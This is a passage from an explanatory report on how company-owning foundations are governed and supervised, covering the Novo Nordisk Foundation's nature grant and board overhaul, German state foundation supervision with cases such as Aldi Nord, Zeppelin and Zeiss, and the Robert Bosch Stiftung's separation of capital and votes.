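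The sum was large but posed little danger to this foundation. Over ten years it comes to about 1 billion kroner a year, compared with the about 9.1 billion the foundation awarded in 2023. The full 10 billion kroner (€1.34 billion) is less than 1% of the €142 billion in assets that Novo Holdings (2025) reported for the end of 2024.

Whether the grant fitted the foundation's purposes was a harder question. The charter does not mention nature or the environment, so the lawyers relied on its final purpose, "humanitarian and social purposes". They argued that fighting the biodiversity crisis is now a natural part of this purpose because of the crisis's effects on the planet and its people. They conceded that someone could read the charter differently and see the grant as an extraordinary decision. The foundation wanted the question settled in advance so that nobody could later cast doubt on its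 right to take part.

The lawyers' reading is possible but broad, because "social purposes" would exclude very little if it covered anything with serious indirect consequences for people. The board revised the charter that September but did not add nature to the foundation's purposes. Adding it would have required a unanimous board and the authority's approval.

Three ministers and two foundation executives signed the agreement on 24 June, five days after the lawyers' request. Økonomiministeriet's *Principaftale mellem regeringen og Novo Nordisk Fonden om naturgenopretning af Danmark* (2024) ("Agreement in principle between the government and the Novo Nordisk Foundation on restoring nature in Denmark") makes the contribution subject to the foundation board's final approval. It does not mention the authority, although the lawyers had told the authority that the foundation would take part only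 if it received a confirmation or consent.

The foundation presumably got an answer it could accept, since it later carried out the plan. But without seeing the answer, outsiders can't tell whether the authority thought consent was unnecessary or gave it, or how broadly it would read "social purposes". Other foundations with similar charter wording would have good reason to want to know.

The government also had an interest in the outcome, because its economy ministry was asking for the money while another part of the government had to decide whether the foundation could lawfully give it. Plesner asked the authority to prioritize the request because of the political timetable. There is no evidence that this affected the answer, but publishing the authority's reasoning would have made that easier to check.

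### Criticism and the first payments

The foundation wrote to the authority again on 18 October 2024 because of media coverage of how it had reached its decision. In the letter, Munk-Poulsen mostly defended the board's role, which suggests that critics had asked whether the executives had committed the foundation without proper backing. He wrote that every board member had repeated their support after an email on 19 June. He also listed three conditions on the foundation's participation: the project had to fit the foundation's purposes, the foundation had to have influence over how the money was spent, and its board had to be able to approve or reject the actual grants.

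The letter shows that the board knew about the project early on, that the chair and vice chair gave the decisive authorisation on 18 June, and that the other members confirmed their support only after the executives had told the government. Since the whole board had backed the idea in May and kept the right to refuse any grant, this looks more like haste than a serious failure of control.

Members of parliament raised a broader objection to another of the foundation's payments, which it had offered for preparing a plan that was the state's responsibility. In September 2024 the Socialist People's Party and the Red-Green Alliance voted against the arrangement in the finance committee. In remarks attached to the funding request by Bødskov and Lund (2024), they objected that there was no precedent for a private foundation financing a state task in this way and that the foundation had private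 interests in the plan. The same concern could apply to the Green Tripartite, but it is about democratic control of public policy, whereas a foundation authority checks whether a foundation may give money away, not whether the state should accept it.

The final framework for the Green Tripartite money gave the foundation considerable control. According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, it chooses the projects itself and does not pool its 10 billion kroner with the government's 43 billion. It plans to divide the money as follows:

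| Use | Share | Amount in kroner |
|---|---|---|
| Converting land to nature and forest | 75% | 7.5 billion |
| Research and innovation | 15% | 1.5 billion |
| Local engagement | 5% | 500 million |
| Reserve | 5% | 500 million |

The research grants fit easily within the charter's "scientific" purposes. The land projects, which will take most of the money, depend much more on the lawyers' reading of "humanitarian and social". Plesner's letter described a project to buy and convert farmland, but the foundation now says it will instead support organisations that already have the skills to do this.

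The Novo Nordisk Foundation announced that two of those organisations, the Danish Nature Fund and the Danish Climate Forest Fund, received a total of 400 million kroner. Its grants in 2026 were often much smaller. They included 25 million kroner for a bird conservation fund and 12 million for a television documentary series about biodiversity and the Green Tripartite, according to the foundation's list of grants.

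### How the foundation replaced the company's board

Novo Nordisk was Europe's most valuable company in 2024, thanks to its weight-loss drug Wegovy. By late October 2025, its shares had fallen by two thirds from their 2024 peak, as sales growth slowed and the American drugmaker Eli Lilly took market share.

The foundation first stepped in that spring. It told the company's board that it wanted more seats and to discuss a faster change of chief executive, according to Nordic Life Science's *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*. In May the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. Sørensen, who had run the company from 2000 to 2016, joined the board as an observer. At the time, the foundation planned to nominate him as a director at the 2026 annual meeting, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Lars Rebien Sørensen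 to join the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*.

Mike Doustdar, a long-time Novo Nordisk manager, took over as chief executive in August and soon announced 9,000 job cuts, more than half of them in Denmark. On 21 October the company announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors would leave at an extraordinary shareholders' meeting on 14 November. The foundation proposed Sørensen as chair for two to three years.

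Each side explained the split in a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. The company said its board and the foundation had been unable to reach a "common understanding" about who should sit on the board. The foundation said the board had been too slow to recognise changes in the American market and too cautious about changing management. It wanted the company to pay more attention to patients who buy drugs without going through an insurer. Sørensen said the company needed "a fresh set of eyes", but he "preferred not to have it coined as a coup". *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change* (Hipwell and Parker, 2025) also described a dispute over how quickly to make changes.

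The two sides seem to have agreed on much of the strategy. Lund's board had appointed Doustdar, and Sørensen said the foundation was "fully aligned" behind Doustdar's restructuring. They disagreed about how quickly to change the board that would oversee it and how many directors to replace. Henrik Poulsen, one of the departing directors, also sat on the board of Novo Holdings and left both boards, so the split was not simply between the company and its owner.

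Shareholders elected Sørensen on 14 November despite objections from minority investors, according to Reuters' *Novo Nordisk chair touts OTC future for Wegovy* (2025). Novo Holdings could have elected him even if every other shareholder had voted against him. The foundation's plan also reduced the number of directors elected by shareholders from eight to six, who serve with four elected by employees.

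### Exceptions to the foundation's own rules

Sørensen had chaired Novo Holdings since 2018. He gave up that post when he became chair of Novo Nordisk, so that he would not chair all three levels of the group. Lars Green, a former finance chief of Novonesis who also sits on the foundation's board, replaced him.

The move still broke several of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's own rules. Its *Novo Group Governance Principles* requires Novo Nordisk's chair to be independent of the foundation and Novo Holdings, partly to reassure other shareholders. Anyone who sits on more than one of the group's boards must sit on boards at neighbouring levels, but after leaving Novo Holdings, Sørensen sat on the boards of the foundation and Novo Nordisk without sitting on the one between them. The foundation's chair or vice chair should also be chair or vice chair of Novo Holdings, and that overlap ended too.

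The foundation's board can make an exception if one is "strictly necessary" for the foundation to be a responsible and capable owner. The exception must be temporary, and the board must record it in its minutes and review it every year. The board approved this text on 6 November 2025, after proposing Sørensen and eight days before the shareholders' meeting.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Novo Group Governance Principles Temporary Exceptions* says the board departed from the rules because it judged that Novo Nordisk's need for a chair with deep experience of the group currently outweighed the need for an arm's-length relationship. The board asked Sørensen to help the new management restore growth and to find a successor who could lead the company into the 2030s. This is a reasonable argument for choosing an experienced insider, but it doesn't show that the exception was strictly necessary,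 because it doesn't explain why nobody else with that experience could have taken the job or why Sørensen had to remain chair of the foundation while he did it.

His position also weakens the checks within the group. Novo Holdings is responsible for overseeing the foundation's stake in Novo Nordisk, and it has enough votes to remove Sørensen from the company's board. But he chairs the foundation committee that selects Novo Holdings' directors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation says he leaves the room when the committee or the board discusses his own positions, and that any board member can propose a different chair at the annual election. It mentions no similar rule for when the committee chooses the Novo Holdings directors who will oversee his work at Novo Nordisk.

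These arm's-length rules are the foundation's own policy, not part of its charter. The law bars the company's executives from chairing the foundation, but it does not bar the company's chair. The national recommendations on foundation governance, which boards must follow or explain why they don't, also allow the dual role. They recommend that at least a third of a foundation's board members be independent, not counting employee representatives. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Statutory report on foundation governance* for 2025 lists four of the seven members concerned as independent, and Sørensen as one of the three who are not.

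The only recommendation the foundation reported not following was the one on board terms, which it sets at one year instead of two to four. The recommendations also say that most of a foundation's board members should not sit on the boards of its subsidiaries. The foundation reported that three of its ten members did, but its breakdown lists seats at Novo Holdings and two smaller companies and omits Sørensen's at Novo Nordisk. Including it would bring the total to four at most, which is still a minority.

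The authority can demand an explanation when a foundation gives none or gives one that is plainly groundless, according to a minister's answer in Folketinget's *KUU Alm.del*, a series of parliamentary committee papers. This power does not cover rules that a foundation has written for itself.

### What investors and other foundations thought

Investors mainly objected to the concentration of power. Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen quoted Evan Seigerman, an analyst at BMO Capital Markets, as saying the foundation's votes gave it "carte blanche". Mikael Bak, head of the Danish Shareholders' Association, wanted an independent chair within 18 months, or by spring 2027, but Sørensen's planned term would end later, between November 2027 and November 2028. Lukas Leu, a portfolio manager at ATG Healthcare, asked why the former chief executive had to be the new chair.

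Other investors thought the old board deserved to be removed. Markus Manns of Union Investment, a shareholder, pointed out that the company had launched Wegovy without enough manufacturing capacity and had underestimated both patients who pay out of pocket and copies of its drugs made by American pharmacies. He thought shareholders might accept weaker governance for a while. The shares fell by about 5% in the days after the announcement. The drop was small compared with their earlier losses and could have had other causes.

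People in Denmark were soon debating foundation ownership in general. By December, Martin Jes Iversen, a researcher at Copenhagen Business School, was arguing that the foundation had damaged the Danish model (Madsen 2025, *Forsker* ["Researcher"]).

Majken Schultz, the chair of the Carlsberg Foundation, said in June 2026 that she would never do what Sørensen had done. She told Kongskov (2026), in *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk* ("Carlsberg owner's chair on Rebien's move"), that the case had confirmed her view that her foundation should go in the opposite direction. She wanted the foundation's board to understand the market and have advisers ready for a crisis, and she wanted the company to know the foundation's "red lines". Kasper Meisner Nielsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, warned in the same article that the affair could make international investors more wary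 of listed companies owned by Danish foundations.

Schultz's criticism carries weight because she is a prominent defender of foundation ownership. Her approach works well if the company's directors respond to the foundation's concerns. Sørensen's side would answer that the foundation had been pressing Novo Nordisk's board for months and still thought the board was moving too slowly. That could justify replacing the directors, but the foundation could still have chosen an independent chair.

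The dispute was still shaping the Danish debate in September 2026, when Niels Peter Louis-Hansen announced his plan to put his Coloplast stake into a new foundation. Ferslev (2026), in *Louis-Hansen satser på fondsmodellen i skyggen af Novo* ("Louis-Hansen bets on the foundation model in Novo's shadow"), welcomed the plan but cited Novo Nordisk as a warning of what a powerful foundation can do.

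## How do the German states supervise foundations that own companies?

German states supervise foundations by checking that their boards obey the law, the charter and the founder's wishes. As in Denmark, the supervisor is an administrative body that can give orders without first going to court. But Germany has no separate act for foundations that own companies. A foundation that controls an industrial group follows largely the same rules as one that owns a few flats, and those rules do not cover how a board should use its votes in a company.

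### One code and sixteen supervisors

Until 2023, German foundation law came partly from the federal Civil Code and partly from the acts of the sixteen states. The federal government proposed a single set of rules in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Vereinheitlichung des Stiftungsrechts* (2021) ("Draft act to unify foundation law"). Parliament passed the reform that summer. Since 1 July 2023, the new sections 80 to 88 of the code have set the rules for creating a foundation, preserving its assets, running its board, changing its charter and closing it down.

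Each state still supervises foundations under its own act, but the states had to bring those acts into line with the federal code. Baden-Württemberg amended its existing act with the *Gesetz zur Änderung des Stiftungsgesetzes für Baden-Württemberg und weiterer Vorschriften* ("Act to amend the Foundation Act for Baden-Württemberg and other provisions") (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2023). North Rhine-Westphalia adopted a new act instead (Land Nordrhein-Westfalen, 2023), as did Schleswig-Holstein with its *Gesetz über rechtsfähige Stiftungen des bürgerlichen Rechts* ("Act on civil-law foundations with legal personality") (Land Schleswig-Holstein, 2023). State foundation supervision does not cover the Robert Bosch Stiftung because it is legally a company, despite its name.

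### What the authority in Baden-Württemberg can do

Baden-Württemberg is a useful example because two large industrial groups, ZF and Zeiss, have their headquarters there. Its foundation authorities are normally the Regierungspräsidien (regional administrations). The *Stiftungsgesetz für Baden-Württemberg* (1977) ("Foundation Act for Baden-Württemberg"), as amended in 2023, sets out most of their powers.

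A foundation comes into existence only when the state authority recognises it. Section 82 of the Civil Code (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2021) requires the authority to do so if the founding documents meet the legal requirements and the foundation seems able to fulfil its purpose permanently, unless the foundation would endanger the common good. The authority cannot refuse because an official thinks the founder's money would do more good elsewhere. According to the Regierungspräsidien Baden-Württemberg, the authorities also help founders write their charters and supply templates, so they can point out unclear clauses before anyone has to interpret them.

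**Information and inspection.** The authority can ask about any individual matter and demand documents. Within six months of the end of each financial year, the foundation must send the authority its accounts, a statement of its assets and a report on how it has fulfilled its purpose. The authority can also inspect the foundation's management, or have someone else do so, at the foundation's expense. If a professional auditor has examined the accounts, the authority should normally not repeat the work, but the auditor must also check whether the foundation has preserved its base capital and spent its money as the charter requires.

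The authority can object to a decision that breaks the law, the founding documents or the charter, and demand that the board reverse it by a deadline. For example, if a foundation's charter forbids selling its shares in a toolmaker but the board votes to sell them, the board may not carry out the sale once the authority objects.

**Orders and substitute action.** The authority can also order a board to do what the law or the charter requires. If the board misses the deadline, the authority can act in its place and charge the foundation, or use the state's ordinary means of enforcement. It also brings the foundation's claims against its board members, in the foundation's name and at its expense. A Danish authority can likewise decide that a foundation should sue its managers, but an American attorney general would usually sue in the state's name.

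The authority can remove a member of any of the foundation's bodies for an important reason, especially a gross breach of duty or an inability to manage properly, and can suspend the member in the meantime. In 1994 the higher administrative court in Münster, in North Rhine-Westphalia, ruled on such a suspension. According to a collection of annotated rulings from TU Dresden, one issue was whether wanting to clear their name entitled a suspended member to a judgment after the suspension had ended.

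If a foundation's board cannot act because members are missing, section 84c of the Civil Code requires the supervisory authority to act in urgent cases. The authority can appoint temporary members, who owe their duty to the foundation, as in Denmark.

Every change to the charter needs the authority's approval. Section 85 of the Civil Code sets stricter conditions the more a change alters the foundation. A board can replace the foundation's purpose only if the foundation can no longer fulfil it permanently or if the purpose endangers the common good. It can make less drastic changes to the purpose, or change other defining provisions, only if circumstances have changed substantially since the founding. It can change minor provisions if doing so makes the purpose easier to fulfil. The founder can tighten or relax these conditions in the original charter. The authority can make a necessary change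 itself if the board does not act in time.

The board must also notify the authority in advance of certain transactions, including burdensome loans and guarantees, certain sales of land, and deals with members of the foundation's bodies. It can go ahead if the authority confirms that the transaction is lawful or raises no objection within two weeks. Selling a company is not on the list, so a board might have to report a large mortgage but not the sale of a controlling stake, unless the sale created some other heavy obligation. Pennsylvania's Act 133, by contrast, directly covers sales of control. In Baden-Württemberg, a founder who wants the foundation to keep the company has to rely mainly on the charter to prevent a sale.

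### What the founder's intent adds

Section 8 of the state act limits supervision to checking whether a foundation complies with the law, its founding documents and its charter. Section 84a of the Civil Code supports this limit by providing that board members do not breach their duty if they follow the law and the charter and can reasonably assume, on the basis of adequate information, that they are acting for the foundation's good. If the toolmaker's foundation chose a cautious chief executive over a bold one after a proper search, the authority would have no grounds to intervene.

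Section 83 of the Civil Code also requires both the supervisory authority and the foundation's board to respect the founder's intent. This is the intent the founder expressed when setting up the foundation or, failing that, what the founder would presumably have wanted. An expert statement to the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, called this original intent the central concept of foundation law. It described state supervision as a guarantee that a foundation's bodies will keep carrying out the founder's decision about the property, forever if necessary.

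This gives the authority more to work with than the charter's text alone. If the charter did not say whether the foundation could sell the toolmaker, the authority could look in the founding documents for signs that the founder wanted to keep the company independent. But the authority would still be asking what the founder wanted, not whether independence was good for the toolmaker or its town. In the Hershey case, Judge Morgan gave weight to the fact that Milton Hershey kept his shares for decades after he signed the deed. Because the German rule focuses on the time of founding, such later conduct could at most help show what a founder had wanted at the start.

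The founder's intent can also make a foundation slow to adapt. If a founder had insisted in 1950 on keeping a typewriter factory, the board would find it hard to justify giving it up, although section 85 allows this if circumstances have changed enough.

### Foundations under lighter supervision

In Baden-Württemberg, a foundation can largely replace state supervision with its own. The state authority cannot object, give orders or remove members of the foundation's bodies as long as the charter provides for an independent control body that appears to ensure proper monitoring. The board also doesn't have to report most transactions in advance, but it must still report those with members of the foundation's bodies. The authority keeps its right to information and its role in charter changes.

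A large foundation that runs a company is more likely than a small one to have a control body, so the state may have the fewest active powers over the foundations with the most economic influence. This is defensible if the control body is good, because its members can meet often and know the business better than a regional official. But the authority has to judge from outside whether the body is really independent.

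Family foundations, which exist mainly to benefit one or more families, do not have to report any of these transactions in Baden-Württemberg, though the state's other powers still apply to them. According to the Deutsches Stiftungszentrum (2024), a German foundation centre, some states leave foundations with private purposes out of their public directories, and some do not keep the directories up to date. The usual argument for lighter supervision is that family members have their own money at stake and will notice if something goes wrong. This argument is weaker when relatives disagree, or when a foundation controls a company with thousands of employees outside the family.

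### A national register delayed to 2028

A national register of foundations is due to start on 1 January 2028 instead of January 2026. A Bundestag committee paper proposed the delay because the conditions for running the register would not be in place in time.

Until then, outsiders have to rely on the state directories. Baden-Württemberg's directory gives a foundation's name, address, seat and purpose, the date of its recognition, and who may represent it. Anyone can consult it, but under the act nobody may presume that an entry is correct. The section that requires the directory was due to expire on 31 December 2026, a year before the national register starts. A copy of the act from March 2026 listed no amendment since June 2023, so the state still had to act to avoid a year without a directory.

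The Stiftung Familienunternehmen und Politik, which lobbies for family businesses, is using the delay to ask for less public access. It wants people to show a legitimate interest before they can see some of the information, according to the Lobbyregister's *Stiftungsregister bürokratiearm und verhältnismäßig ausgestalten* (2026) ("Make the foundation register unbureaucratic and proportionate"). That would protect families' privacy but make it harder for employees or journalists to find out who runs the foundation that controls a company.

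### Aldi Nord and a change to one charter

Three family foundations own the discount supermarket chain Aldi Nord. The Markus foundation has 61%, and the Jakobus and Lukas foundations have 19.5% each. Major decisions need the agreement of all three, so whoever controls one of the smaller foundations can block a decision about the whole company.

Berthold Albrecht, a son of Aldi Nord's founder, changed the charter of the Jakobus foundation in December 2010, two years before he died. The change reduced the influence of his wife and children on the foundation's board. The district of Rendsburg-Eckernförde, a rural local authority in Schleswig-Holstein that supervised the foundation, approved the change. Berthold's family contested it. An administrative court found the change invalid in 2016, but the state's higher administrative court upheld it in December 2017.

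The district's approval of a charter therefore helped decide who could veto decisions at one of Europe's largest retailers. The courts were deciding only whether the change was lawful, and the district had no power to choose between the two sides of the family on business grounds either. Its role was important because the family disagreed.

### The attempt to restore the Zeppelin foundation

Count Ferdinand von Zeppelin, the airship pioneer, set up a foundation in Friedrichshafen in 1908. In 1947 the government of the French-occupied part of Württemberg dissolved it and transferred its assets to the city. Those assets now include more than 90% of ZF Friedrichshafen, a large car parts maker.

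The city still runs them under the name Zeppelin-Stiftung, but as a separate fund without legal personality. The city council sets the fund's charter, which was last rewritten in 2006 and 2007, according to the Zeppelin-Stiftung. The mayor represents the fund on ZF's supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the company's executives. ZF announced that Simon Blümcke took over Andreas Brand's seat on the board when he succeeded Brand as mayor.

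The count's great-grandson, Albrecht von Brandenstein-Zeppelin, and his son asked the Regierungspräsidium in Tübingen to restore the original foundation. They argued that the 1947 order was void. If they had succeeded, the city might eventually have had to give up its stake in ZF. The authority refused in December 2016 for several reasons, which Regierungspräsidium Tübingen (2016) set out:

- The 1947 order had the form of a law, and under Germany's constitution only a court can set a law aside.
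- The order was lawful in any case, because in the circumstances of the time the foundation could no longer fulfil its purpose, which was mainly to promote airship travel.
- The applicants did not belong to any of the old foundation's bodies, and being descendants of the founder gave them no legal right to apply.
- A settlement of 1952 and a waiver of 1990 prevented them from seeking the foundation's restoration.
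- They had waited so long that they had forfeited any right to demand it.

The administrative court in Sigmaringen dismissed the descendants' lawsuits in January 2020, as reported in Regierungspräsidium Tübingen's *Verwaltungsgericht Sigmaringen weist Klagen von Albrecht von Brandenstein-Zeppelin und dessen Sohn ab* (2020) ("Sigmaringen administrative court dismisses claims by Albrecht von Brandenstein-Zeppelin and his son"). It found the claims inadmissible, so it did not rule on whether the 1947 order was valid.

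The refusal left control of ZF with elected local politicians. The state's foundation act applies only to foundations with legal personality, so the city's fund mainly comes under the rules for municipal property. Restoring the old foundation would have put ZF's shares under a separate board and the Regierungspräsidium's supervision. The change would therefore have added to the authority's own responsibilities. Its first reason for refusing was that it lacked the power to restore the foundation.

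### Zeiss and the ministers who help govern it

The physicist Ernst Abbe created the Carl Zeiss foundation in Jena in 1889. It owns all the shares in the optics group Carl Zeiss and the glassmaker Schott. The foundation ran both businesses directly until a reform in 2004 turned them into stock companies.

The state helps govern the Carl Zeiss Foundation as well as supervise it. The science ministers of Baden-Württemberg and Thuringia form its administration and work with a foundation council that includes experienced business executives. Ernst Abbe's original statute gave the highest role to the government department responsible for the University of Jena.

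Abbe had tied control of Zeiss to a government office, so the dispute after the Second World War over which German government was legitimate became a dispute over who controlled the company. Jena was in the Soviet zone, and the company's western managers had moved to Heidenheim in Württemberg. An East German regional council claimed the governing role that Abbe had given to the state. West Germany's highest civil court rejected the council's authority to act for the foundation, but in 1966 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed a lawsuit that the council had authorised in the foundation's name to go ahead.

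Unlike a supervisor, a public official who sits on a foundation's governing body can argue and vote against a lawful plan they consider unwise, within the limits of the charter. But if that official is a minister, there may be nobody left to check them independently. Under section 3 of Baden-Württemberg's act, a ministry that administers a foundation also carries out the foundation authority's tasks for it.

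### Who can make an authority act

A founder who meets the conditions is entitled to have the foundation recognised and can sue if the authority refuses. The foundation can challenge an order in the administrative courts, or sue for approval of a charter change. Board members can contest their removal by the authority. If a board lacks the members it needs to function, people with a legally recognised stake can ask for an emergency appointment.

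Outsiders have far fewer options. In February 2024 Munich's administrative court (VG München) rejected an urgent application by a founder's heir to stop the recognition of a family foundation. The court explained in *Erfolgloser Dritteilantrag gegen Anerkennung einer Familienstiftung* (2024) ("Third party's unsuccessful urgent application against recognition of a family foundation") that the rules on recognition protect the founder. Supervision normally affects other people only indirectly, even if they gain or lose a great deal from it. The court applied the code as it stood before the 2023 reform, but the new text does not favour heirs either, since they cannot revoke the founding act once the founder has applied for recognition.

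By the same reasoning, a company's employees, customers or neighbours would find it very hard to force an authority to act against the foundation that owns it. They can send the authority evidence and ask it to investigate, but it has no general duty to them that they could enforce in court. Hershey's alumni were in much the same position in Pennsylvania. German law gives unusual weight to the founder's intent, but after the founder's death it relies mostly on the foundation's own bodies and the state, rather than the founder's family, to enforce that intent.

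## Why is the Robert Bosch Stiftung outside German foundation supervision?

The Robert Bosch Stiftung is outside foundation supervision because it is legally a charitable limited liability company (GmbH). *Stiftung* is German for "foundation", but associations and companies may use the word too. Even if the Stiftung were a foundation, its supervisor would have little influence over Bosch, because the Stiftung has no votes there. Most of the votes belong to a partnership of ten people who choose their own successors, and no public authority reviews how they vote.

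### A company with a foundation's name

Bosch has its headquarters in Baden-Württemberg, where the foundation act (2023) applies only to foundations with legal personality. The Stiftung is instead registered as a company, HRB 109 in Stuttgart's commercial register. The state's foundation authority therefore can't give it orders, remove its managers or veto changes to its articles.

The founder, Robert Bosch, avoided creating a foundation because he did not want to entrust his company's future to the state or put his life's work under foundation supervision, according to Kögel and Berg (2011), in *Die Unternehmensverfassung des Hauses Bosch als Grundmodell der Doppelstiftung* ("The Bosch corporate constitution as the basic model of the double foundation"). Rainer Kögel is a lawyer and Dieter Berg was then running the Stiftung, so their account is a sympathetic one. But what happened to the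 Zeppelin and Zeiss foundations soon after Bosch's death in 1942 gave his worry some support.

A foundation needs the authority's consent to change its purpose or internal constitution, as Raue's *Gutachten zur Wahl der Rechtsform des NSU-Dokumentationszentrums* (2023) ("Opinion on the choice of legal form for the NSU documentation centre") explains. The shareholders of a GmbH, by contrast, can generally change its articles by a three-quarters majority. The Stiftung's shareholders are the members of its own board of trustees, who numbered eight in its accounts for 2025. They hold their shares in trust, and when their term ends they must transfer them for a fixed €1,000 to a successor chosen by the company. They can't make money from their position, but they don't answer to any outside shareholders either.

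The Gänsheide-Stiftung, which the Robert Bosch Stiftung administers, is also outside foundation supervision. It is a dependent foundation, a fund with its own charitable purpose but no legal personality, which a trustee keeps separate from its other assets. The state's supervisors, the Regierungspräsidien Baden-Württemberg, say that foundation law does not cover such funds. *Erscheinungsformen von Stiftungen* ("Forms of foundation"), a guide from the town of Gerlingen, where Bosch has its headquarters, likewise describes state supervision as applying to foundations with legal personality.

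The Stiftung once held a larger fund of this kind, the Otto und Edith Mühlschlegel Stiftung, which supported older people and had assets of about €51 million. Under agreements from 2000 and 2002, the fund was to continue permanently. In Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Jahresabschluss und Lagebericht 31. Dezember 2023* ("Annual accounts and management report"), the management announced that it intended to dissolve the fund by its own decision and absorb the assets, which it did in 2024. The money stayed with a charity, but no foundation authority had to approve the closure, as it would have for a foundation with legal personality.

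### Who has the capital and who has the votes

The figures in Bosch (2026), a corporate profile, confirm that the capital and the votes are almost completely separate:

| Holder | Share of capital | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Bosch Stiftung GmbH | about 94%, including Gänsheide's 2% | none |
| ERBO II GmbH, a charitable company set up by the family | about 5% | none |
| Robert Bosch GmbH, the operating company itself | about 1% | none |
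| Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG | 0.01% | about 93% |
| The founder's descendants | 0.001% | about 7% |

The family owned about 7.4% of the capital until the transfer announced in Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH* (2020). It gave roughly 5.4 percentage points to ERBO II and 2 to Gänsheide, and kept 0.001% of the capital and its 7% of the votes.

The Industrietreuhand has even less at stake for its size. If Bosch lost €1 billion in value, the Stiftung would bear about €940 million and the Industrietreuhand about €100,000. The Novo Nordisk Foundation would bear 28% of the same loss at Novo Nordisk, or €280 million.

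### Why the executors separated votes from dividends

In 1921 Robert Bosch set up the company that later became the Stiftung, with seven men he trusted as its shareholders. They also became the executors of his will, which gave them 30 years to find a structure that would secure both the business and his charitable aims. Between 1962 and 1964 their company bought most of the heirs' shares at a moderate price and adopted charitable articles. It then held about 86% of Bosch's capital, but it transferred the votes attached to those shares to a new company, now the Industrietreuhand. The charity took the name Robert Bosch Stiftung in 1969.

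Tax was one reason the Stiftung gave up its votes. In the 1960s the tax authorities treated a charity with more than 25% of a company's votes as running a business, so the Stiftung would have had to pay tax on its dividends. Kögel and Berg call this decisive in their history, but when they answer critics who see the structure as tax avoidance, they say the executors mainly wanted a clear separation between business and philanthropy. Both motives probably mattered, because the tax rule alone doesn't explain why the Stiftung gave up every vote when it could apparently have kept a quarter of them.

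Hans Merkle, who then ran Bosch, described another advantage of the split in 1972. The Robert Bosch Stiftung quotes him as saying that it let the foundation pursue its charitable aims "without thereby questioning the company's own business practices as such". The charity can choose projects without considering Bosch's interests. But it also has no say in what the company does, whereas Danish law expects a foundation to be an active owner.

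### The ten partners

The Industrietreuhand is a limited partnership. Its two general partners are personally liable for its debts, and its eight limited partners had each contributed €6,000 when Kögel and Berg described it. When a partner leaves, the partners choose a successor by majority vote. At least some partners serve fixed terms. Bosch announced that Renate Köcher, a pollster, left in March 2025 because her term had ended.

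Bosch's annual report for 2024, *Ambitions*, lists the partners at that time. Stefan Asenkerschbaumer, a former deputy chief executive of Bosch, chaired their meetings. The others included Christof Bosch, the family's spokesman, as well as business leaders and professors. Bosch's current chief executive, Stefan Hartung, and his deputy, Christian Fischer, were partners too. Seven of the ten partners held shareholder seats on Bosch's supervisory board, which had ten such seats.

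Two of the company's top executives therefore helped choose the people who control its votes. They know the business well and could not outvote the other eight, but Danish law generally bars a controlled company's management from choosing its own overseers in this way.

According to Bosch, the partners' task is to safeguard the company's long-term existence, and especially its financial independence, in line with the founder's will. That task is not a duty to serve the public. Partners also owe loyalty to the partnership under general partnership law, but normally only the partnership or another partner can go to court over it.

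The Industrietreuhand's partners have to deal with conflicts of interest themselves. Gerd Chrzanowski, who runs the Schwarz Group, joined in April 2025 and left a year later because Schwarz's and Bosch's businesses increasingly overlapped. Both sides agreed to his departure as a precaution. If they had disagreed, no foundation authority could have removed him.

### What the tax office can do

The Stuttgart tax office for corporations is the public body most directly concerned with the Stiftung's charitable purpose. It checks whether the articles commit the Stiftung exclusively to charitable purposes and whether its work and spending match them. As a rule, a German charity must spend its income within two years, though it can put some into reserves. The Stiftung's *Transparency* page lists an exemption notice for 2021 that was issued in March 2023, so the office may finish its check well after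 the year it covers.

If the office finds a serious breach, it can withdraw the exemption from corporation tax and trade tax. This would cost the Stiftung relatively little, because a German company with a large stake in another company generally pays tax on only 5% of the dividends. The Robert Bosch Stiftung received €166.1 million from Bosch in 2025, so about €8.3 million would have been taxable. At a combined rate of roughly 30%, the bill would have been about €2.5 million. It would be much larger if the Stiftung dropped the rule that ties its assets to charity, because the office could then charge tax for the previous ten years.

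The tax rules also discourage the Stiftung from getting involved in the business. A charity can normally hold shares in a company as a tax-free investment, but the holding can become a taxable business if the charity has considerable influence on the company's day-to-day management. Kögel and Berg therefore advise against having mostly the same people run the charity and the company. They also warn that a charity that stays out entirely can leave a dangerous gap in control, and recommend filling it with a separate body like the Industrietreuhand. That body has no charitable status for the tax office to withdraw.

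### Company law, auditors and employees

Under company law, the Stiftung's managers owe it a duty of care, but dismissing or suing them is mainly up to its shareholders. The state can dissolve a GmbH whose unlawful conduct endangers the common good, but this remedy is for extreme cases and is of no use against a charity that is merely passive.

Company law makes the Stiftung easier to look up than many real foundations, because outsiders can legally rely on the commercial register but not on the states' foundation directories, as the Deutscher Bundestag noted in the 2021 reform bill. The Stiftung also publishes audited accounts and voluntarily follows the stricter reporting rules for large companies.

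The accounting firm EY audits both Bosch and the Stiftung, checking whether their accounts are accurate and follow the law. In its report on the Stiftung's 2023 accounts, EY gave no opinion on the section that describes the charitable work, an omission German law allows. An auditor might notice missing money, but would not normally object to a weak grant programme or to the way the Industrietreuhand voted.

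Employee representatives have more influence over the operating company. They hold ten of the twenty seats on Bosch's supervisory board, and most of them come from works councils or the metalworkers' union, IG Metall. They help appoint the company's executives and can question plans for plants and jobs. However, the chair, who is a general partner of the Industrietreuhand, has a second vote in a tie. The employee representatives also have no right to seats in the Industrietreuhand and cannot remove its partners. They represent the workforce, whose interests don't always match the public's.

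None of these checks makes anyone responsible for enforcing a public purpose on the Industrietreuhand. The tax office and the Stiftung's own shareholders deal with the charity, which has no votes in the company. The company has no charitable purpose for the employee representatives to enforce.

### Independence and its price

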